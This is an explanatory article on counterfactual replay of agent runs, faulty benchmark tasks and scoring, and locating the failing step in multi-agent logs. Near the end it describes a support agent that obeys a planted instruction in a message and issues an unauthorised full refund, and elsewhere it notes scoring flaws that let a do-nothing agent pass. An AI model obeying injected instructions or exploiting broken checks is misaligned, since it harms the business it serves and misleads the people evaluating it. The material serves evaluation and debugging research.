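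### Replaying one patient's illness

To replay a recorded illness under a different treatment, an investigator needs a *structural causal model*, which describes a system as fixed rules plus chance inputs. For the sepsis patient, the rule is

$$S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t,U_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the patient's state at step $t$, $A_t$ is the treatment, and $U_t$ is all the randomness that affects the step. The function $f$ is deterministic, so the same state, treatment and $U_t$ always lead to the same next state. The treatment does not affect $U_t$.

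The investigator first infers the chance events by keeping only the values of $U_t$ that would have produced the recorded illness. The investigator then changes the treatment, and finally replays the illness with the inferred chance events and the new treatment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl named these steps abduction, action and prediction.

The record rarely determines $U_t$ exactly, so replays of the same patient can differ. Oberst and Sontag drew five replays per patient. Each replay matches the record until the new policy first chooses a different treatment, whereas a fresh simulation of a similar patient could differ from the start.

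### One death under two treatments

Suppose a very large and perfectly run trial shows that 30% of patients die under treatment A and 10% die under treatment B. One patient received A and died. The probability that this patient would also have died under B depends on how much the group who would die under A overlaps with the group who would die under B, as the table shows for 100 patients.

| How chance acts | Die under both | Die only under A | Die only under B | Survive both | Chance of death under B for a patient who died under A |
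|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike under both treatments | 10 | 20 | 0 | 70 | One third |
| Independently | 3 | 27 | 7 | 63 | 10% |
| In opposite directions | 0 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0 |

Every row gives 30 deaths under A and 10 under B, so all three fit the trial perfectly. No amount of further data of this kind would help to choose between them, because each patient in the trial receives only one treatment. Writing $D_A$ and $D_B$ for death under each treatment, the chance the investigator wants is

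$$P(D_B\mid D_A)=\frac{P(D_A\text{ and }D_B)}{P(D_A)}$$

The trial gives a denominator of 0.3 but only narrows the numerator to between 0 and 0.1, because the patients who would die under both treatments cannot outnumber those who would die under B. The answer can therefore be anything from 0 to one third.

Statisticians usually report the complement, the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that the patient would have survived without the treatment that preceded the death. Here it lies between two thirds and 1. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) explains that frequency data alone cannot identify this probability, even when nothing distorts the comparison between the groups. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes an assumption, *monotonicity*, that allows a randomised experiment to identify its exact value. In this example,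 monotonicity means that nobody who would survive under A would die under B, and the probability is then two thirds. A single patient with a fatal allergy to B would make the assumption false, and the trial could not identify that patient.

The death was more likely than not avoidable whichever value in the range is correct, because even the lower limit of two thirds is above one half. If B killed 20% of patients instead, the probability of necessity would lie between one third and 1, so whether the death was more likely than not avoidable would depend on the assumption. If both treatments killed 30%, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A hospital choosing a treatment for its next patient doesn't need the assumption, because B's lower death rate is enough to show that it is the better choice.

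### The Gumbel-max rule

With many possible next states, the investigator needs a more general rule for how chance carries over from one treatment to another. Oberst and Sontag proposed one based on a known method of drawing random outcomes:

$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_j\{\log P(j\mid S_t,A_t)+g_j\},\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$$

$P(j\mid S_t,A_t)$ is the probability that state $j$ comes next, and each $u_j$ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Each possible next state gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random term $g_j$ that follows a Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score occurs. This rule selects each state $j$ with probability exactly $P(j\mid S_t,A_t)$.

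The rule assumes that, in a replay, the new treatment changes the probabilities but the random bonuses stay the same. In the two-treatment example, a patient dies under A if the bonus for death exceeds the bonus for survival by more than $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, which happens 30% of the time. Under B the difference must exceed $\log(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.20, which happens 10% of the time. Everyone who would die under B would therefore also die under A, so the rule gives a patient who died under A a one-third chance of dying under B, the same answer as the first row of the table.

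Other rules fit the same probabilities but lead to different replays. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states, whose chances are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the original treatment and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under the alternative. A simulator could draw one number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into intervals, one for each state. Suppose the patient went to state 2 under the original treatment. Under the alternative, the same number leads to state 3 if the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to state 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3.

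An investigator with a simulator and its saved random numbers can therefore get a definite answer that depends on an arbitrary choice in the code. A simulator with identical probabilities but different code could give a different answer from the same numbers.

State 3 is an odd result in this example, because the alternative treatment made it less likely and left state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such results with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. If state $i$ occurred, with probability $p_i$ under the original treatment and $p'_i$ under the alternative, a replay may end in state $j$ instead only if

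$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In other words, the new treatment must have raised the chance of $j$ relative to that of $i$. The Gumbel-max rule always satisfies this condition. With only two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity, which is why the rule gave one third above. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish their rule from others that produce the same probabilities.

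Checking the replays against average results does not help either. Oberst and Sontag prove that if the model's probabilities are right, the average replayed reward over all recorded patients equals the new policy's expected reward. The proof holds for any rule that reproduces those probabilities. In the table above, the predicted death rate under B is 10 per 100 patients in every row, although the rows differ in which patients would die.

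### What the replays revealed

Oberst and Sontag compared each patient's recorded outcome with the most common outcome in that patient's five replays under the learned policy. In about 10% of the 1,000 records, the patient had died but, according to the replays, would most likely have lived. An investigator who trusted the replays would have blamed the doctors' decisions for about 100 deaths.

They then compared the replays for one of these patients with the full record, which included glucose readings that the model had never received. The learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet in all five replays the patient went home soon afterwards. Because diabetes and large swings in glucose are fairly rare, the model had learned that patients usually go home when their other three vital signs are normal and treatment stops.

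Oberst and Sontag intended the method to pick out cases for a doctor to check against the patient's chart. Used this way, it revealed a dangerous fault in the learned policy that the average scores had hidden. But the replays were unreliable for judging the doctors.

### Calculating a range instead of assuming a rule

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for the highest and lowest probability of each replayed step across all the causal models that fit the known probabilities. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grew exponentially with the number of states and actions. The formulas were 4 to 251 times faster than sampling with the Gumbel-max rule in five test environments.

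Without further assumptions, the range for a step can be as wide as 0 to 1, and wide ranges compound over a long run. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and add a condition of their own. An outcome that occurred must be at least as likely in the replay as in a new run, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't must be no more likely in the replay than in a new run. The Gumbel-max rule can violate this condition. In one small example, a state that the patient could have entered but didn't has a 60% chance in a new run and 65% in the Gumbel-max replay.

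For the patient who died under A, these assumptions raise the lower limit on the chance of death under B from 0 to 10%, leaving a range from 10% to one third. The range does not narrow to the single value of one third because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to what happened to the recorded patient, while Oberst and Sontag's condition also covers patients who survived A.

The formulas can also help an investigator find a better course of action for a recorded run. Lally and colleagues looked for the policy with the best worst-case result, meaning its result under the least favourable causal model that still fits. Over 100 recorded sepsis runs, its worst-case score averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy chosen with the Gumbel-max rule. They had optimised their policy for this measure, so it was bound to do at least as well, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend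 on the assumed rule. For one recorded run that ended in death, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

The 2025 formulas require exact probabilities, which investigators rarely have. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) allows for probabilities estimated from a limited number of runs. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti tested the paper's method on a grid game with partly random moves, estimating what a better policy would have scored in 100 recorded runs. The table gives the average limits.

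| Runs used to estimate the probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

Increasing the number of runs from 10,000 to a million narrows the range from 215 points to 148. Even with exact probabilities, the range is still 138 points because the causal model is unknown. More data therefore removes only part of the uncertainty about what would have happened.

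The 2026 method also finds the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a given average result. In one recorded run of the grid game, the agent moved into a fire. If its second action had been to turn back towards the start, the agent would have avoided the fire in most replays but never reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the method leaves the second action alone and corrects the move into the fire, and the agent reaches the goal in more than 60% of replays. Which action is to blame therefore depends on whether the investigator judges the run by avoiding the fire or by reaching the goal. The Gumbel-max rule often underestimated the number of changes needed, which could lead an investigator to blame one decision when correcting it would not have been enough.

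### Effects through other agents and through the environment

Changing an action can also affect the outcome by altering what others do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the sepsis simulator in which an AI system recommends a treatment each round and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

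In one failed run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. According to the replays, treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the recommendation and given vasopressors instead. That change would have affected the patient directly and also led the AI and the clinician to make different choices later.

To separate these effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a third, artificial run. The action at step 10 stays as recorded, so the patient's next state is unchanged, but both agents later take the actions they would have taken after the override. Let $Y$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $\tau$ be the recorded run. $Y_a$ is the outcome after the override and $Y_I$ the outcome of the artificial run. Then

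$$\underbrace{E[Y_a\mid\tau]-Y(\tau)}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{E[Y_I\mid\tau]-Y(\tau)}_{\text{through agents}}+\underbrace{E[Y_a\mid\tau]-E[Y_I\mid\tau]}_{\text{through environment}}$$

In the example, the total effect is 0.82. Of this, 0.374 (45.6%) goes through the agents and 0.446 (54.4%) goes through the environment, which here is the patient's condition.

One could also measure the environment's part by changing the action at step 10 and keeping every later action as recorded, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this figure and the effect through the agents don't always add up to the total. The reason is the same as in the cold store, where the gain from one repair depended on whether the other was already in place. Their formula changes the agents' later choices first, so it counts any interaction as part of the environment's effect.

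Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the split on 600 failed runs and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The effects through the clinician and through the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%, so the researchers divided the joint effect using the Shapley value. The clinician's share fell as they made the clinician trust the AI more, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation.

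Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the split to assign blame. A clinician might reasonably be expected to foresee how a treatment will affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond later. Leaving out the effect that passes through the AI's later choices would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. The other 26.5% is not necessarily the AI's fault, because the calculation doesn't show whether its later recommendations were reasonable.

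The environment's share of an effect depends on whose action the investigator changes, so it does not measure bad luck either. In another experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model acting as planner told two game characters to fetch pink objects and deliver them. The researchers replayed the run with one character forced to pick up a green object instead. The effect on the score passed partly through that character's later actions and partly through the environment, where penalties depended on the colour of the object it carried. They then replayed the run with the planner forced to ask for the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the agents, because the planner could not act on the game world directly.

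To determine how chance carries over, Triantafyllou and colleagues also order the possible states and assume that a larger chance input never leads to a lower state. They repeated the sepsis experiment with five other orders and got similar average results. The split for an individual patient could still change, and they suggest that ranges like those of Lally and colleagues could replace the single figures.

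### What an investigator needs first

These methods are safe to use only with a trustworthy simulator or model of the environment. The model of the sepsis patients predicted a reward of 0.81 for a policy that earned −0.27, so there was little reason to trust its replays of individual patients. An investigator can test a model by comparing its predictions with new runs, preferably under a policy other than the one that produced the records. The limits that Lally and colleagues calculate account for a small number of runs, but not for a variable missing from the model.

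The records must also contain everything about the environment's state that affects what happens next. This is easier in a game than in a hospital, where charts omit much of a patient's condition. Lally and colleagues leave environments with partly hidden states to future work.

Finally, there must be no unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experienced doctors who treat patients more aggressively when they sense a severe underlying illness. Those patients do worse whatever the treatment, so aggressive treatment can look harmful in the records even if it helps. Oberst and Sontag created this kind of problem when they deleted glucose and diabetes, which the doctors' policy had used to choose treatments. Assigning treatments at random prevents the problem. An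 investigator can often log every input a software agent's policy received, which leaves much less room for a hidden influence on its actions.

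## Web and coding tasks that fail because the test environment is faulty

Developers can investigate an agent's failure by giving it the same task again, but even a complete log of a failed run doesn't show whether any agent could have succeeded. A test website may lack the only link that leads to the goal, or the grading program may reject a correct answer.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on 500 websites that a language model had written for web agents to practice on. The sites imitated shops, banks, clinics and other services, and came with 6,842 tasks. An automatic search found a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks.

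One task, buying a wireless mouse for under 30 dollars, was impossible for any agent, however good its policy. The shop listed the mouse at 24.99 dollars, but the product page gave the price as 34.99. The link to the cart was missing, and the "Add to cart" button changed the page on screen but not the cart's contents in the database. The final check required the order to be marked as placed, but no button at the checkout could do that.

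### Assigning blame by elimination

To decide which failures were the agent's fault, the researchers needed a measure of how far each run had got. They split every task into conditions that a program could check. For the mouse, the agent had to open the right product page, the price had to be within the limit, the mouse had to be in the cart, the checkout form had to be valid, and the order had to be placed. The progress score is the weighted share of conditions met:

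$$\Psi(s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s$ is the state of the site, $\phi_i(s)$ is 1 if condition $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the condition's weight. The researchers then put each failed run through a series of checks and stopped at the first one that applied:

1. If a search finds no sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, that completes the task, the environment is invalid.
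2. If the site rejected a change to its database during the run, or the database ended up breaking its own rules, the cause is a faulty state update.
3. If the run ended with a progress score above 0.8 but failed the final check, the reward does not match the task.
4. Otherwise, the policy is to blame. It may have clicked the wrong element, missed a necessary step or run out of time.

They also repaired the sites in repeated rounds. In each round, predefined checks and language-model reviewers looked for defects, and a program corrected them. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds.

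| Measure | Raw sites | Repaired sites |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per site | 12.4 | 3.3 |
| Tasks with a known route to success | 48.6% | 94.8% |
| Success rate of human testers | 36.9% | 91.4% |
| Database updates that broke the site's rules | 18.7% | 2.8% |

Invalid environments and faulty state updates were the leading causes of failure on the raw sites. Both became rare on the repaired sites, where most remaining failures were the policy's errors in planning or choosing what to click.

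The table allows a rough estimate of the share of failures caused by invalid environments, assuming agents attempt every task equally often. On the raw sites, 51.4% of attempts cannot succeed, so invalid environments account for more than half of all failures for any agent. On the repaired sites, 5.2% of attempts cannot succeed. The trained agent succeeded in 58.7% of its attempts there, so invalid environments would account for about one in eight of its failures.

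### Weak points in the rule

The search in the first check can pass an impossible task, and the agent may then be blamed for failing it. To measure how often this happened, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran a separately written search on 720 tasks and replayed 240 of them by hand. The original search had wrongly passed 12.4% of tasks on raw sites and 2.3% on repaired ones. The first check can also excuse an agent that fails on a broken site but would have failed on a working one too, because the rule records only one cause per run.

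The second check has a similar problem. A site rejects a database change if the conditions for it aren't met, so an agent could cause a rejection by its own mistake, such as trying to place an order too early. In training, each rejection lowers the reward by 0.2, as if the agent were at fault, but the rule counts it against the environment. A single rejection is enough for the rule to attribute the failure to the environment, even if the agent recovers from it and fails for another reason.

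The result of the third check can depend on how the developers divided up the task. Suppose an agent does everything right except place the order for the mouse. If the five conditions have equal weight, its progress score is exactly 0.8, which is not above the threshold, so the check attributes the failure to the policy. With six equally weighted conditions, the score would be 0.83, and the check would attribute the same failure to the reward. But stopping just before the end is an ordinary agent mistake, and the researchers list running out of time before submitting the order as a policy error.

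The "policy" category then covers all remaining failures, including those caused by bad luck, step limits that are too short for this agent, or pages whose text omits information the agent needed.

A more direct test is to intervene by repairing the suspect part and running the same agent again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the scoring program and the environment in this way before blaming the agent. If the agent buys the mouse once the shop is repaired, the broken shop caused the failure. If it still fails, the agent has a fault of its own that the broken shop had hidden.

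### Faulty tasks in established benchmarks

Developers choose between models partly by their scores on public benchmarks, which have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its code passes tests that the agent cannot see. Engineers screened the tasks in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description did not mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere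 in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Success on a faulty task can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes from its training data.

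OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision found 200 of its 731 tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so even on the lower count, at least 7.7% of the 731 tasks must have been both broken and passed. Some of the tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass.

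Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. One of them, τ-bench, includes airline requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. It counts these tasks as successes if the booking database stays the same, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had stopped working because real websites had changed.

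Several audits have examined WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common websites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes a review of 229 tasks that three different agents had all failed. About 134 of these tasks had a wrong answer key, an ambiguous description or faulty scoring. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers WebArena and four other benchmarks, and reviews individual "fail" verdicts instead of tasks. The reviewers found that 10.7% of the verdicts were scoring errors and another 4.7% came from broken tasks.

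| Audit | What the reviewers checked | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that one model often failed | 59.4% |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks, 286 of them closely | 27.4% or 34.1% of all tasks |
| Zhu and colleagues, OSWorld | 46 Chrome tasks | 28% |
| *WebChoreArena*, WebArena | 229 tasks that three agents all failed | About 58.5% |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | "Fail" verdicts from five benchmarks | 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%) |

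The two highest figures come from audits that selected tasks agents often failed. Repeated failure by different agents is therefore an easy way to find faulty tasks, and *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) proposes it as a routine check. On one of that benchmark's tasks, three agents got the physics right but failed because of an error in the scoring program. The developers' check had missed the error because their reference solution used the same code as the scoring program. Unanimous failure is a reason to inspect a task but doesn't prove it faulty, since reviewers found no fault in roughly 40% of the WebArena tasks that all three tested agents failed.

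Reviewers can also be too generous to an agent. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) requires reviewers to show two things before overturning a "fail": that the agent met the task's requirements, and that the scoring program rejected the run because of a documented limitation, such as an overly strict text match. Reviewers give the most weight to the site's records, then to screenshots, and never let the agent's own account override either.

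### The computer as part of the environment

Even a sound task can be harder on one computer than on another. In the Terminal-Bench benchmark, agents carry out tasks by typing commands, and each task has a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares success rates on the benchmark under six resource settings, from the recommended amounts to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

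Crashes explain only part of this gap. Under the strictest limit, 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors, often because the system shut down a program that briefly used too much memory. Tripling the limit reduced these errors to 2.1%, but any change in the success rate was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the crashed runs would have failed even without the crash.

When the limit was raised from triple resources to none, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory made new approaches possible. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of software libraries, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and stay within it. The failure occurs only with both the tight limit and the wasteful approach, so the agent and the environment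 share responsibility for it, as the reward and data did for the cold-store robot's broken crates.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with 10 attempts at each. Anthropic advises scepticism about any gap below 3 points between agents' scores unless their computing set-ups match.

Terminal-Bench adopted the method in version 4.0, which also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. Its version numbers now show whether a correction requires new runs. If the agent's environment changes, the agents have to be run again because they might act differently, but if only the scoring program changes, regrading the old runs is enough.

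### Chance and repeated runs

An agent's score also varies by luck. For an agent that succeeds on 70% of 500 independent tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}}\approx0.0205$$

or about 2 points. For the difference between two such agents it is about 2.9 points. Two equally good agents would therefore differ by 3 points or more about 30% of the time, and a 3-point gap can't be credited to either policy.

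This calculation assumes that each agent gets a fresh random sample of tasks. Giving both agents the same 500 tasks removes some of the noise, as do the paired tests that Bista recommends. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the noise that remains by running 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

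More runs reduce the noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of the whole benchmark, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma=1.5$, that is 4 runs for a 3-point difference, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point.

Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words did not make the runs identical, because of small variations in how computers carry out the calculations. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed slightly in phrasing. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

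Repeated runs also show which tasks an agent fails every time and which it fails only sometimes. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases. The table compares these results with those of two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

| Agent | Solved in all five runs | Solved in some | Solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
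| Devstral-2 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 16% | 37% | 47% |

Half of the cases changed between pass and fail across GLM-5.1's runs, although its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. If an agent genuinely solves a task even once, the task is possible and the agent has the necessary skill, so its failures on that task are due to unstable behaviour or chance in the environment. If it never succeeds, either the agent lacks the skill or the task is faulty, and someone has to inspect the task to find out which.

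Five failed runs are weak evidence that an agent consistently can't do a task. An agent with a 45% chance of success on each run would fail all five about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, an agent that fails 64 times in a row, the number of attempts OpenAI gave o3, probably has less than a 5% chance of success on each attempt.

Saving the computer's state and repeating the same actions from it measures how much of the unstable behaviour comes from the environment. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with desktop tasks in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*. The result differed from the original in fewer than 1% of states, mostly because of changing advertisements and colours. Yet the success rates of some of their agents had standard deviations of 3 or 4 points across three runs, so most of that variation probably came from the agents. Some test environments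 are less stable. *Surfer 2* (2025) points out that in WebArena, changes left behind by one run can affect the next.

### When the faulty environment is used for training

A fault that gives an agent the wrong score in testing will also change what the agent learns if the fault is present during training. In the broken shop, pressing "Add to cart" did not change the database, so the agent made no progress and still received the small penalty for each step. Training there would make the agent less likely to press the button, even though pressing it is correct in a working shop.

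When an agent is trained on a benchmark, faults in the scoring become faults in the reward. An agent trained on τ-bench's airline tasks would get the same reward for doing nothing when asked to change a non-refundable ticket as for reading the rules and refusing. A test that passes only if the code uses the name `get_annotation` would reward an agent for guessing that name and fail an equally good repair that used another. Both are cases of reward misspecification, even though the fault is in the test software rather than in a reward formula.

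Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured the harm from each type of defect by putting one type at a time back into repaired sites and retraining the agent. Defects that made tasks impossible, such as missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms, did the most harm. Implausible or badly formatted content was the most common defect in the raw sites, but it often did little harm because the agent could still complete the task. Repairing the most common defects first would therefore have been a poor plan.

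They also trained small agents on raw and repaired sites and tested them on three outside benchmarks. "Final reward only" means the agent earned reward only for completing a task, while "progress reward" also gives credit for the conditions it met along the way.

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, final reward only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
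| Repaired sites, progress reward | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Repairing the sites while using only the final reward clearly improves performance on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On WebArena, the gain from this is within the margin of error, and the evidence supports repair combined with a progress reward.

An environment that runs without errors may still be unfit for training. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that language models could write robot simulators that ran correctly but in which the robot could not learn the task, because what it observed, what earned reward and what ended an attempt did not fit together.

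An agent trained on the raw practice sites keeps the bad habits it learned there. When it fails on a working website, the search finds a route to success, the database behaves correctly, and the run may stop well short of the goal. Under the rule, the failure is then attributed to the policy, which is correct for that run, although the root cause is in the practice sites.

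## Finding the step that lost the task in teams of language-model agents

After developers trace a failure to the policy, they still have to search a long log for the mistake. A run may have a hundred steps, and in a team of language-model agents, several agents share them, such as one that plans, one that browses the web and one that reads files. To repair the team, developers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. They can have a person or a language model read the log, or restart the run from different points and see how it ends.

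### Reading the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for the first approach. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by 127 teams. An algorithm designed 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The remaining team, Magentic-One, is a general-purpose system designed by people, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

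The benchmark's labels rest on an imagined correction. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ replaced by a correct action and the later steps adjusted to fit. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one gets the label. Three experts read the logs and judged what a correction would have done, without carrying any out. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log.

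Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so the published labels show one answer even where the experts had at first disagreed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a software engineer and the model Claude Opus 5.5 followed the same written rules to mark the first mistake in each of 30 failed coding runs. The engineer and the model agreed on only 15 of them.

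Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the decisive error. The model either read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table gives GPT-4o's average accuracy over both kinds of team, with and without access to the correct answer to the team's question.

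| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step was less than 3 points better than guessing, and reading the whole log was worse than guessing. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

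An approximate answer can still save time. On Magentic-One's logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, because some of the errors on single runs cancel out in the totals. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though the methods are unreliable on any single run.

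Newer models do somewhat better. *ReCast* (2026) reports results for step-by-step reading with three 2026 models, which found the right step in 30% to 32% of the logs in one of Who&When's two sets and 17% to 21% in the other. GPT-4o's best scores with that method were about 26% and 9%. Specialised methods score higher still. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both sets among the methods it compares. All of those methods are still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

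Most of these methods still depend on a model's guess about an untested correction. *CoLFA* (November 2026) prompts the model to assess how correcting an action would have affected the outcome. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a tool that gives firmer evidence. It turns tool specifications and policies into rules that a program can check, logs each violation, and looks for the first step from which the run could not recover.

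### Problems with the labels

Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by inserting the error themselves. Who&When Pro, described in *CatchBench* (2026), has 12,326 runs made this way. But inserting an error can leave traces, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that help a model identify the error without diagnosing it. Some of the runs also have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026).

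The position of the labels can inflate scores too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied failed runs on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal, and by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up.

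Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for decisive steps. They applied the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state, then searched each failed run for the earliest change after which those actions could no longer produce that state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. The share was about 2% for the shop tasks and nearly 40% for the airline tasks. On these 66 failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend correcting every published score by subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that doesn't use the log's content. Several published systems still have a clear advantage after this correction.

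Even careful readers of a failed run may be looking for different steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) marks the earliest step where a run departed from a sound state in a way that led to failure. This step can come before the decisive error. In 40 of the 95 failed runs it covers, the departure was a decision by an agent. A developer might want to repair either step, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer will count the other as wrong.

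### Restarting from a chosen step

*Resampling* means restarting an agent many times from a chosen point in a recorded run to see how often it acts the same way or reaches the same outcome. This provides a measurement in place of an imagined correction.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, models a run as a structural causal model, the kind that Oberst and Sontag used for sepsis patients, and defines five interventions on a step:

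- draw the agent's action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the agent sees
- switch to a different model from that step onwards.

The agent then makes all its later decisions afresh. Since these vary, the software repeats the run many times and compares the failure rates.

Shah's example is a support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The agent made the decision one step before it issued the refund, although someone reading the log might blame the later step. Resampling the decision gives the agent a chance to refuse, which resampling the confirmation can't do because the agent has already issued the refund.

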